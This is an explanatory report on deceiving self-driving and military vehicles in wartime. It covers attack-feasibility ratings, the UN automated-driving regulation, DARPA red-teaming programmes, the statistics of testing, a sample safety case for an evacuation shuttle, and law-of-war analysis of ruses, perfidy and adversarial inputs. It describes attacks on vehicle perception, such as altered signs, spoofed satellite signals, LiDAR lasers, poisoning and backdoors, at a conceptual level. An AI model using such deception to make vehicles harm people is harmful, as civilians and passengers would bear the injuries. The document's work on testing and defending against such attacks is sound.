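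War also changes the results of a security analysis. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate how feasible an attack is, and one common method considers the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attack requires. Bates scored attacks on military vehicles in much the same way. An attack that needs a laboratory and a spare vehicle gets a low feasibility rating if the expected attacker is a car thief, but a higher one if it is a state, which has both. Anyone who moves a civilian vehicle into a conflict therefore has to redo the ratings, even if the vehicle has not changed.

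### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved a regulation that will add requirements specifically for self-driving vehicles. Under a 1958 agreement, vehicles approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, China and Canada voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition.

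The United Nations (2026) sent member countries the formal notice of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The Korea Herald counts 62 parties to the 1958 agreement, so 13 objections would stop it. That is unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the effective date about a month after the vote, which does not match the UN's notice.

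Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor their vehicles after sale. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and, according to WAM, drive at least as well as a competent human.

Comparing the vehicle with a competent human driver could help with deception. Such a driver would seldom mistake a stop sign with a few stickers on it for a speed-limit sign, so a manufacturer would struggle to defend a vehicle that did. The comparison is less useful for attacks on senses that people do not have, such as aiming a laser at a LiDAR. An assessor could still ask whether a human driver would have hit the obstacle that the laser hid.

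In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed a change to the draft's rules on reporting incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE reasoned that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached its fallback condition in an unsafe place, and did not define such a place. The draft calls the fallback condition a "mitigated risk condition", close in meaning to the minimal-risk condition. The final text may differ, but under the version SAE described, a robotaxi that was in doubt and stopped across a fire station's entrance might count as having done what it should.

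If operators must report only failures to stop, a regulator could go months without learning that an enemy is repeatedly forcing vehicles to stop. Fleet operators in a conflict zone should record the location and duration of every unplanned stop, even if the law doesn't require it.

### Military rules and test programmes

Armies generally approve their own vehicles outside these civilian rules. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 version requires testing to show that such a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. This testing requirement is closer to the problem of adversarial inputs than anything in the civilian standards above. The directive also calls for legal review of weapons.

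But the directive excludes unarmed platforms. A self-driving supply truck could therefore use the same perception stack as an armed robot without having to pass the directive's tests. Other military testing rules would still apply to the truck, and a commander could choose to hold it to the stricter standard.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run two programmes on deceiving AI. The first, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), ended in 2024. It produced open tools for testing models, including a platform called Armory, and research on defences. Curran and colleagues describe how some studies count any wrong label as a success while others require the attack to evade a defence, so their results cannot be compared. GARD's tools help with this problem by letting different teams run the same attack on the same model.

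A later DARPA program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. DARPA directed it at ground and aerial systems close to deployment and planned to combine attacks on AI models with cyber attacks and electronic warfare. This is closer than testing a model alone to the combination of jamming and deception described earlier.

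Neither programme certifies a vehicle. Even a successful SABER exercise would show only how one version of a system withstood one team's attacks. Bates puts the lifetime of a military vehicle at about 20 years, long enough for many new attacks to appear, so an army would need to repeat such exercises throughout that time.

### Why mileage is weak evidence

Self-driving companies often cite the distance their vehicles have driven. A long record is useful evidence about ordinary traffic, but it takes an enormous distance to say much about rare events. If a vehicle completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies:

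$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a vehicle has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At 1% per journey, a fleet making 50 journeys a day would have a failure every two days on average.

The numbers are much larger for fatal crashes. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's death rate is no higher, its maker would need about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 68 years to cover that distance, and a major software update partway through would cast doubt on the evidence from earlier miles.

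Mileage is also weak evidence of how vehicles will handle events that affect all of them at once. Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of driverless experience in the same post that explained why its cars had stalled in San Francisco. The company had coped with smaller power cuts, but no number of miles driven with working traffic lights and a short queue for help could have shown how its cars would handle a citywide one. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued in Reuters' report that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake.

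An enemy makes the problem worse because the trials stop being random. Let *f<sub>a</sub>* be the chance that attack *a* succeeds and *w<sub>a</sub>* the share of tests that use it. Random tests estimate the average on the left, while an enemy looks for the maximum on the right:

$$\sum_a w_a f_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_a f_a$$

Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of object, position and lighting that might deceive a vehicle, and two of them always work. The average success rate across all the combinations is 0.2%. If testers try 300 combinations at random, they will miss both of the dangerous ones about 49% of the time. The enemy needs only one, and could find it by trying combinations at random on a captured vehicle. This would take about 334 attempts on average, or 17 days at 20 attempts a day. After that, the attack would work every time until someone repaired the software.

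A red team works more like the enemy, because it learns from each attempt and concentrates on whatever comes close to working, but its result is harder to express as a probability. If five specialists with full access find no way to cause a collision in eight weeks, that is useful evidence that the vehicle can withstand an enemy with similar resources, but weaker evidence that it can withstand one with a year and a larger laboratory. A report should therefore state the team's time, access and skills along with its findings.

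Once the red team has found the most promising attacks, repeated trials become useful again. If an attack fails in all 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is no more than about 1%. But if they test 20 attacks this way, there is a greater chance that at least one result is misleading. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, they need roughly 600 trials of each, or 12,000 in total. They could run most of these in simulation, then repeat a sample on a track to check that the simulated sensors respond like real ones.

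### A safety case for an evacuation shuttle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This sketch is for an imaginary fleet of driverless shuttles that take civilians 8 kilometres from a hospital to a railway station, in a city within range of enemy drones. Each shuttle carries ten passengers and an attendant who can drive it. All the numbers are illustrative.

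No journey through a city under attack is completely safe, so the main claim of the safety case has to be that the shuttle exposes passengers to less danger than the best available alternative. If there are enough buses and willing drivers, that alternative is a bus with a human driver. If the drivers have fled, it may be walking or staying in the hospital. Evacuees have little real choice about accepting the risk, so the safety case should name an official, independent of the company running the fleet, who accepts it on their behalf.

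#### Attackers and operating conditions

The case then states which attackers it covers.

| Attacker | Assumed ability | What the case must show |
|---|---|---|
| A local agent | Places objects or signs beside the route, with no inside knowledge | No collision, and no forced stop longer than two minutes |
| An electronic warfare unit | Jams all radio links and sends false satellite signals | The shuttle reaches a refuge without outside help |
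| A state laboratory | Has captured a shuttle and knows its software and monitors | No collision at the route's speed limit, though some stops are acceptable |

This argument does not cover mines, shelling or gunfire. They are still reasons not to send the shuttle, and a military or civil authority has to assess them before each departure. Otherwise, a shuttle would look safe just because its cameras were hard to fool.

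The operational design domain covers this one route, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h, with no thick smoke. A crewed vehicle surveys the road each morning, and the survey expires after 24 hours or after any shelling nearby. Refuges lie every 400 metres, so a shuttle moving at 10 km/h can reach the next one in under two and a half minutes. The shuttle must be able to finish its journey without a satellite signal or communications, because the second attacker can take away both.

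#### Tests

The red team receives a shuttle, the software and a description of every monitor. It tries to cause a collision, a wrong turn or a long stop, and it may combine methods. The developer repairs each weakness, and the team then repeats all its earlier attacks and tries new ones. The tests run in a closed loop and include journeys without attacks for comparison.

The safety case should label its evidence by type. Simulation can cover thousands of variations in light and position. Component tests can show whether a new LiDAR resists a laser. Only tests with a whole shuttle, on a track with rubble and missing road markings, can show whether the attendant takes over in time. The case should also include records from any similar vehicles that have already served in the war, with a warning that an enemy may not yet have tried to deceive those vehicles.

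To test for ordinary failures, the fleet could complete 3,000 practice journeys without passengers. If none failed, the estimated failure rate would be at most about one in 1,000 journeys. At 50 journeys a day, that could still mean one failure every 20 days, so the safety case must separately show that failures at low speed with an attendant aboard seldom hurt anyone.

#### Monitors and fallback

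The shuttle compares its sensors' readings with one another and with its recent readings, using checks like those in the previous section. The checks' detection rates are valid evidence in the safety case only if they were measured against adaptive attacks.

False alarms also need a limit. At an average of 20 km/h, the journey takes 24 minutes, or 14,400 frames at ten a second. If the operator accepts one needless stop in 100 journeys, the monitors may trigger a stop on at most one frame in about 1.4 million. No single-frame check in the earlier tests had a false-alarm rate close to that low, so the shuttle should slow down at the first alarm, and stopping should be an option only if the doubt lasts.

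If the software can find a safe path, the shuttle continues to the next refuge at 10 km/h while the attendant watches the road with a hand on the brake. If it cannot, the attendant drives. If neither can continue, the shuttle stops, unlocks its doors and tells the passengers which way to walk. That last step needs a rehearsal with passengers from the hospital, some of whom may be unable to walk.

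#### Limits on fleet-wide failure

The San Francisco and Zoox cases justify giving shuttles that fail together a separate part of the argument. Only one shuttle may be in each 400-metre stretch, so each has a refuge ahead that no other shuttle needs. The operator runs at most ten shuttles on a route with 20 refuges, which leaves spares if rubble blocks some of them.

No shuttle should depend on remote confirmation to leave a junction. The operator should test this by disconnecting the whole fleet from the network during a drill, with the traffic lights off and every shuttle on the road. Disconnecting only one shuttle would not reveal the queues and blockages that appear only when all of them need help.

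The operator installs new software on two shuttles first, then on the others after several days without trouble. Bates points out that military vehicles can receive updates during regular servicing instead of by radio, which removes one way for an attacker to reach them. The shuttles return to a depot every night, so they can be updated there. Each shuttle has its own cryptographic keys, so the operator can revoke those of a captured shuttle without disconnecting the rest. The operator also keeps some human-driven buses in reserve, because a flaw in the shared software could put every shuttle out of service at once.

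#### Conditions for withdrawal

The case lists in advance the events that end or restrict the service, since people running an evacuation will be under pressure to carry on. The whole fleet halts if nobody can explain a collision, if needless stops exceed the agreed limit, if the red team finds an attack that causes a collision, or if the morning survey does not take place. If two unexplained stops occur on the same stretch of road within a day, that stretch is closed until someone has inspected it.

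Regulators already withdraw part of a vehicle's operational design domain in peacetime. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways over what KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) calls an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

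An enemy who learns the rules for withdrawing the shuttles can try to trigger them. Two well-placed false obstacles, made cheaply from painted boards, could close a stretch of road. Keeping the exact limits secret would help for a while, but an evacuation plan that can switch to the reserve buses or another route within minutes is better protection. If the plan cannot work without the shuttles, the official in charge will find it hard to withdraw them when the evidence justifies it.

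## What does the law of armed conflict say about deceiving a vehicle?

The law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other, and most ways of misleading a vehicle's perception system are lawful in themselves. Deception becomes unlawful if it abuses the protection the law gives to people such as civilians and medics, or if it makes a vehicle harm civilians in ways the law forbids. Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving only a machine can count as abusing that protection, and about when the deceiver becomes responsible for what a vehicle hits.

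The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). According to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, 174 states are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, but the treaty's rule allowing ruses also applies to them as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding. The treaty predates self-driving vehicles, so lawyers must interpret how it applies to them.

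### Ruses, perfidy and protected emblems

Article 37 permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It also bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples of perfidy include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

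A painted board that a vehicle's software mistakes for a wall is a ruse, because the law does not require anyone to spare a wall. But a soldier who lies in the road pretending to be wounded, then shoots the driver who stops to help, commits perfidy.

Article 38 separately bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other protective emblems and signals, whether or not anyone is hurt. Price (2020), in an article on perfidy in cyberspace, gives the example of troops who misuse a flag of truce only to delay the enemy, and so do not kill by perfidy. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck also breaks the law, even if no enemy comes near it.

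States differ on whether it is lawful to capture an enemy by falsely claiming protection. The International Criminal Court's version of the offence covers killing and wounding but omits capture, according to the Case Matrix Network, which compiles law on international crimes. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes a US military manual that suggests such captures may be lawful. Price adds that armies capture people but only "seize" objects. On that reading, Article 37 would not stop an enemy from using a false claim of protection to take an empty supply truck. Using a red cross to do so would still break Article 38.

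### Can a machine's confidence be betrayed?

Software can label a truck as an ambulance without believing anything, so Price argues that perfidy requires a deceived human. He reads "adversary" as meaning a person and "confidence" as meaning human trust, and he notes that the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refers to the confidence of "one or more persons".

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, records a disagreement among experts about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. Its example is malware that a pacemaker accepts as a genuine update and that then kills the wearer. Most of the experts thought this was perfidy, but a minority thought perfidy requires betraying a human's confidence.

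Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, preferred the human reading. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he reasoned that machines cannot be fooled because they only execute their programming. Velenczei, in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), similarly concluded that the law as currently understood leaves little or no room for perfidy against an autonomous system.

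Both then joined Samuel White in arguing the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). The article describes an uncrewed convoy that transmits medical identification codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected and holds fire, and the convoy then releases drones that kill people. The three writers consider this perfidy because the software did what the law requires in response to a false signal. If it were not perfidy, they argue, the software that most reliably spared ambulances would be the easiest to exploit, and armies would have a reason to make their software ignore protective signals.

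That is a strong argument about the rule's purpose, but Price's reading fits the words better. The wording would matter especially in a criminal trial, where judges usually interpret offences narrowly.

The disagreement matters less when a person makes the final decision. Price accepts that the person deceived need not be the one who dies. If an operator calls off a strike because software has mislabelled a truck as an ambulance, a human has been deceived, and Kwik thinks perfidy is easier to argue in that case.

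A pattern can look meaningless to people but make software report an ambulance. Article 38 may not cover such a pattern, because it is not obviously a protective emblem. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a false ICRC email address would count. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat the pattern as perfidy if someone designed it to obtain protection and then exploited that protection to cause harm. Proving that purpose could be difficult, because the deceiver may know only that the pattern stops the enemy from firing, not which label the software gives.

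No court appears to have decided whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. The Case Matrix Network cites a 1995 ruling in the Tadić case that found the ban on perfidy had come to cover civil wars. That ruling relied on a Nigerian judgment about rebels who pretended to be civilians, so it concerned deceiving people rather than machines.

### When does deception count as an attack?

The strictest duties towards civilians apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". As Kwik explains, an attacker must verify the target, take all feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In operations that are not attacks, a party must still distinguish civilians from combatants and take constant care to spare civilians,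 but it does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

A sticker is not violent, so lawyers look at its consequences, as they do with cyber attacks. Kwik illustrates this with a fictional scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An occupying army's enemy hands out turtle figurines at a market, printed with a pattern that the software in the army's automated guns classifies as a rifle. The guns then shoot villagers who are carrying the figurines. MIT researchers had already made a turtle that fooled an image classifier in this way.

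The enemy in the story never takes over the guns, so each side can claim that it had too little control to be responsible for protecting the villagers. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, carried out through the other side's guns.

Under the general test in his longer article, deception is an attack if the deceiver intends it to cause violence or can reasonably foresee that it will. The table applies his five categories to vehicles and drones.

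| Deceiver's aim | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the owner's own forces | A supply truck rams another in its convoy | Yes |
| Harm civilians | A robotaxi drives into a crowd | Yes |
| Cause harmful errors, whoever suffers | A truck swerves at whatever is nearby | If the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm |
| Avoid recognition | A drone overlooks a truck | Usually not |
| Make the system less accurate in general | Poisoned training data cause errors of many kinds | If the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm |

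Kwik designed these categories for destructive systems such as weapons, so they need care when applied to vehicles. He seldom counts avoiding recognition as an attack, because a weapon that fails to recognise a target usually does less harm. But a vehicle may run over a person it fails to recognise in the road. A hiding attack on a moving vehicle can therefore be an attack in the legal sense, and the expected harm matters more than the type of error.

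Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to qualify as an attack if nobody knows where or when the enemy will use the model. A backdoor is more likely to qualify because the deceiver chooses when to trigger it. That control is also evidence of intent. Because intent is otherwise hard to prove, Kwik urges the system's owner to keep records and investigate failures.

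#### Where other lawyers disagree

The *Oslo Manual*, another non-binding guide by experts, gives foreseeability less weight. According to Kwik, it holds deceivers responsible as attackers if they choose a weapon's target, or if they intend the weapon to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the deceiver only foresees indiscriminate strikes, the manual suggests that the deception may breach the duty of constant care, but the weapon's owner remains the attacker. Kwik would treat the deceiver as the attacker in this case too, because the owner often cannot detect an adversarial input before it takes effect.

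William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, also takes a narrower view of what counts as an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he finds a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to cause harm. If the state deflects the weapon without choosing a new target, he thinks it may be difficult to call this an attack, because the violence still comes from whoever fired it. He presents these as preliminary thoughts and expects many cases in between to be difficult.

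Boothby's concern is reasonable for missiles. If jamming a missile counted as an attack whenever a miss was foreseeable, a city's defenders would have to weigh the harm from weapons that someone else had fired at them. But his reasoning applies poorly to a supply truck or robotaxi, because there was no violence to deflect before a false signal made the vehicle hit someone. Kwik's test therefore seems better suited to ordinary vehicles, though no court has adopted it for them.

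### A pattern that hides a military truck

A pattern that stops a drone's software from recognising a military truck is camouflage, which Article 37 lists as a lawful ruse. The same would apply to the dazzle-painted trucks in Ukraine. Using such a pattern is not normally an attack, because it makes violence less likely. Kwik mentions a broader view, under which serious interference with military operations counts as an attack. That view would make little practical difference here, since hiding a truck usually adds little risk to civilians.

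The risk grows if the drone might hit a nearby bus instead. Under Boothby's reasoning, the drone's owner would still be the attacker, while Kwik would ask whether the truck's crew could foresee the strike. Either way, the crew must take constant care to spare civilians, and should keep the truck away from the bus if possible. The pattern might also hide the truck from civilian vehicles on the same road, so the crew should avoid leaving it where those vehicles could hit it.

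An army could instead make the drone's software report a crowd of civilians around the truck, so that a strike would appear to cause excessive harm. The treaty bans human shielding, but Kwik is initially inclined to think this deception does not count, because no real civilians are in danger. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### A false signal that halts a supply vehicle

A military supply vehicle is normally a lawful target under Article 52, which covers objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A false satellite signal or a phantom wall that only stops the vehicle is a ruse directed at that target, and probably not an attack. On the broader view that Kwik describes, a serious enough disruption of supplies could still count as an attack.

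Any strike on the stopped vehicle is an attack, so its planners must consider where the deception will make the vehicle stop. If it will stop beside a school, they must count the expected harm to people in the school. If the deception will foreseeably send the vehicle off a bridge, the deception is itself an attack and requires the same precautions.

False satellite signals can also mislead civilian drivers and ambulances within range. The duty of constant care is therefore a reason to limit a signal's reach and duration, and to stop the deception if it starts to endanger those drivers or ambulances.

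A phantom civilian in the road is a harder case than a phantom wall, because the law would protect a real civilian. If the vehicle stops and the enemy kills a soldier escorting it, whether this is perfidy may depend on whether a machine's confidence counts as an adversary's. If nobody is aboard and the enemy only takes the cargo, Article 37's ban does not apply either way, because nobody has been killed, injured or captured.

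### An altered sign that sends a robotaxi into a crowd

If someone alters a road sign to make a robotaxi hit a crowd of civilians, the crowd is the object of an attack. This resembles Kwik's turtle scenario, in which he finds a breach of Article 51's ban on attacking civilians and a possible war crime. Taking precautions cannot make the act lawful. Article 49 defines an attack as violence against "the adversary", but reading that term to exclude the crowd would defeat the ban on attacking civilians.

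The law is harder to apply when a sign meant for military trucks also misleads a robotaxi into a crash. A sign on a public road may affect every passing vehicle with the same weakness, and Article 51 prohibits attacks by means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Under Kwik's test, the sign could therefore be an unlawful indiscriminate attack if the crash was foreseeable. Under the *Oslo Manual*'s approach, it might only breach the duty of constant care. To comply with either rule, a deceiver has to keep the sign away from civilian traffic and remove it when it is no longer needed.

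An army could turn a robotaxi into a military objective by using it to carry soldiers. If it is unclear whether a robotaxi is being used this way, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that it is still civilian, since civilians normally use it. The crowd remains protected in either case.

### What must the vehicle's owner check?

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An armed uncrewed ground vehicle clearly needs this review. It is unclear whether an unarmed supply truck does, because Article 36 does not define "means of warfare". The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms, but it does not determine what the treaty requires. A company's robotaxi falls outside Article 36 unless a state adopts it for warfare. An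 adversarial input designed to cause crashes may need its own review, as a new means of harming the enemy.

The text does not specifically require reviewers to consider deception. Kwik argues that ideally they should, and cites Boothby's view that states must do everything feasible to protect weapons against known interference that would make them indiscriminate. This duty covers only foreseeable and identifiable threats. Kwik would find it easier to fault a state that recklessly approved a model trained on unsafe data than one that took reasonable care but missed a well-hidden backdoor.

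White, Kwik and Velenczei still treat how reviews should handle manipulated recognition as an open question. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, warns that abstract legal rules can lead reviewers of complicated systems to overlook important factors. But researchers have published so many attacks on cameras and LiDAR that a reviewer could hardly call all of them unforeseeable. A careful state would repeat the relevant tests after a major software update.

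Kwik writes that commanders may rely on a successful review but must still watch for signs that the enemy has compromised the system. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. If an army learns that altered signs are sending its trucks into crowds, it cannot keep using the trucks in the same way and blame the enemy.

Robotaxi companies have no such review duty under the treaty, but a government at war must take precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. If it knows that an enemy is deceiving robotaxis, it may have to suspend the service or keep the cars off the affected roads.
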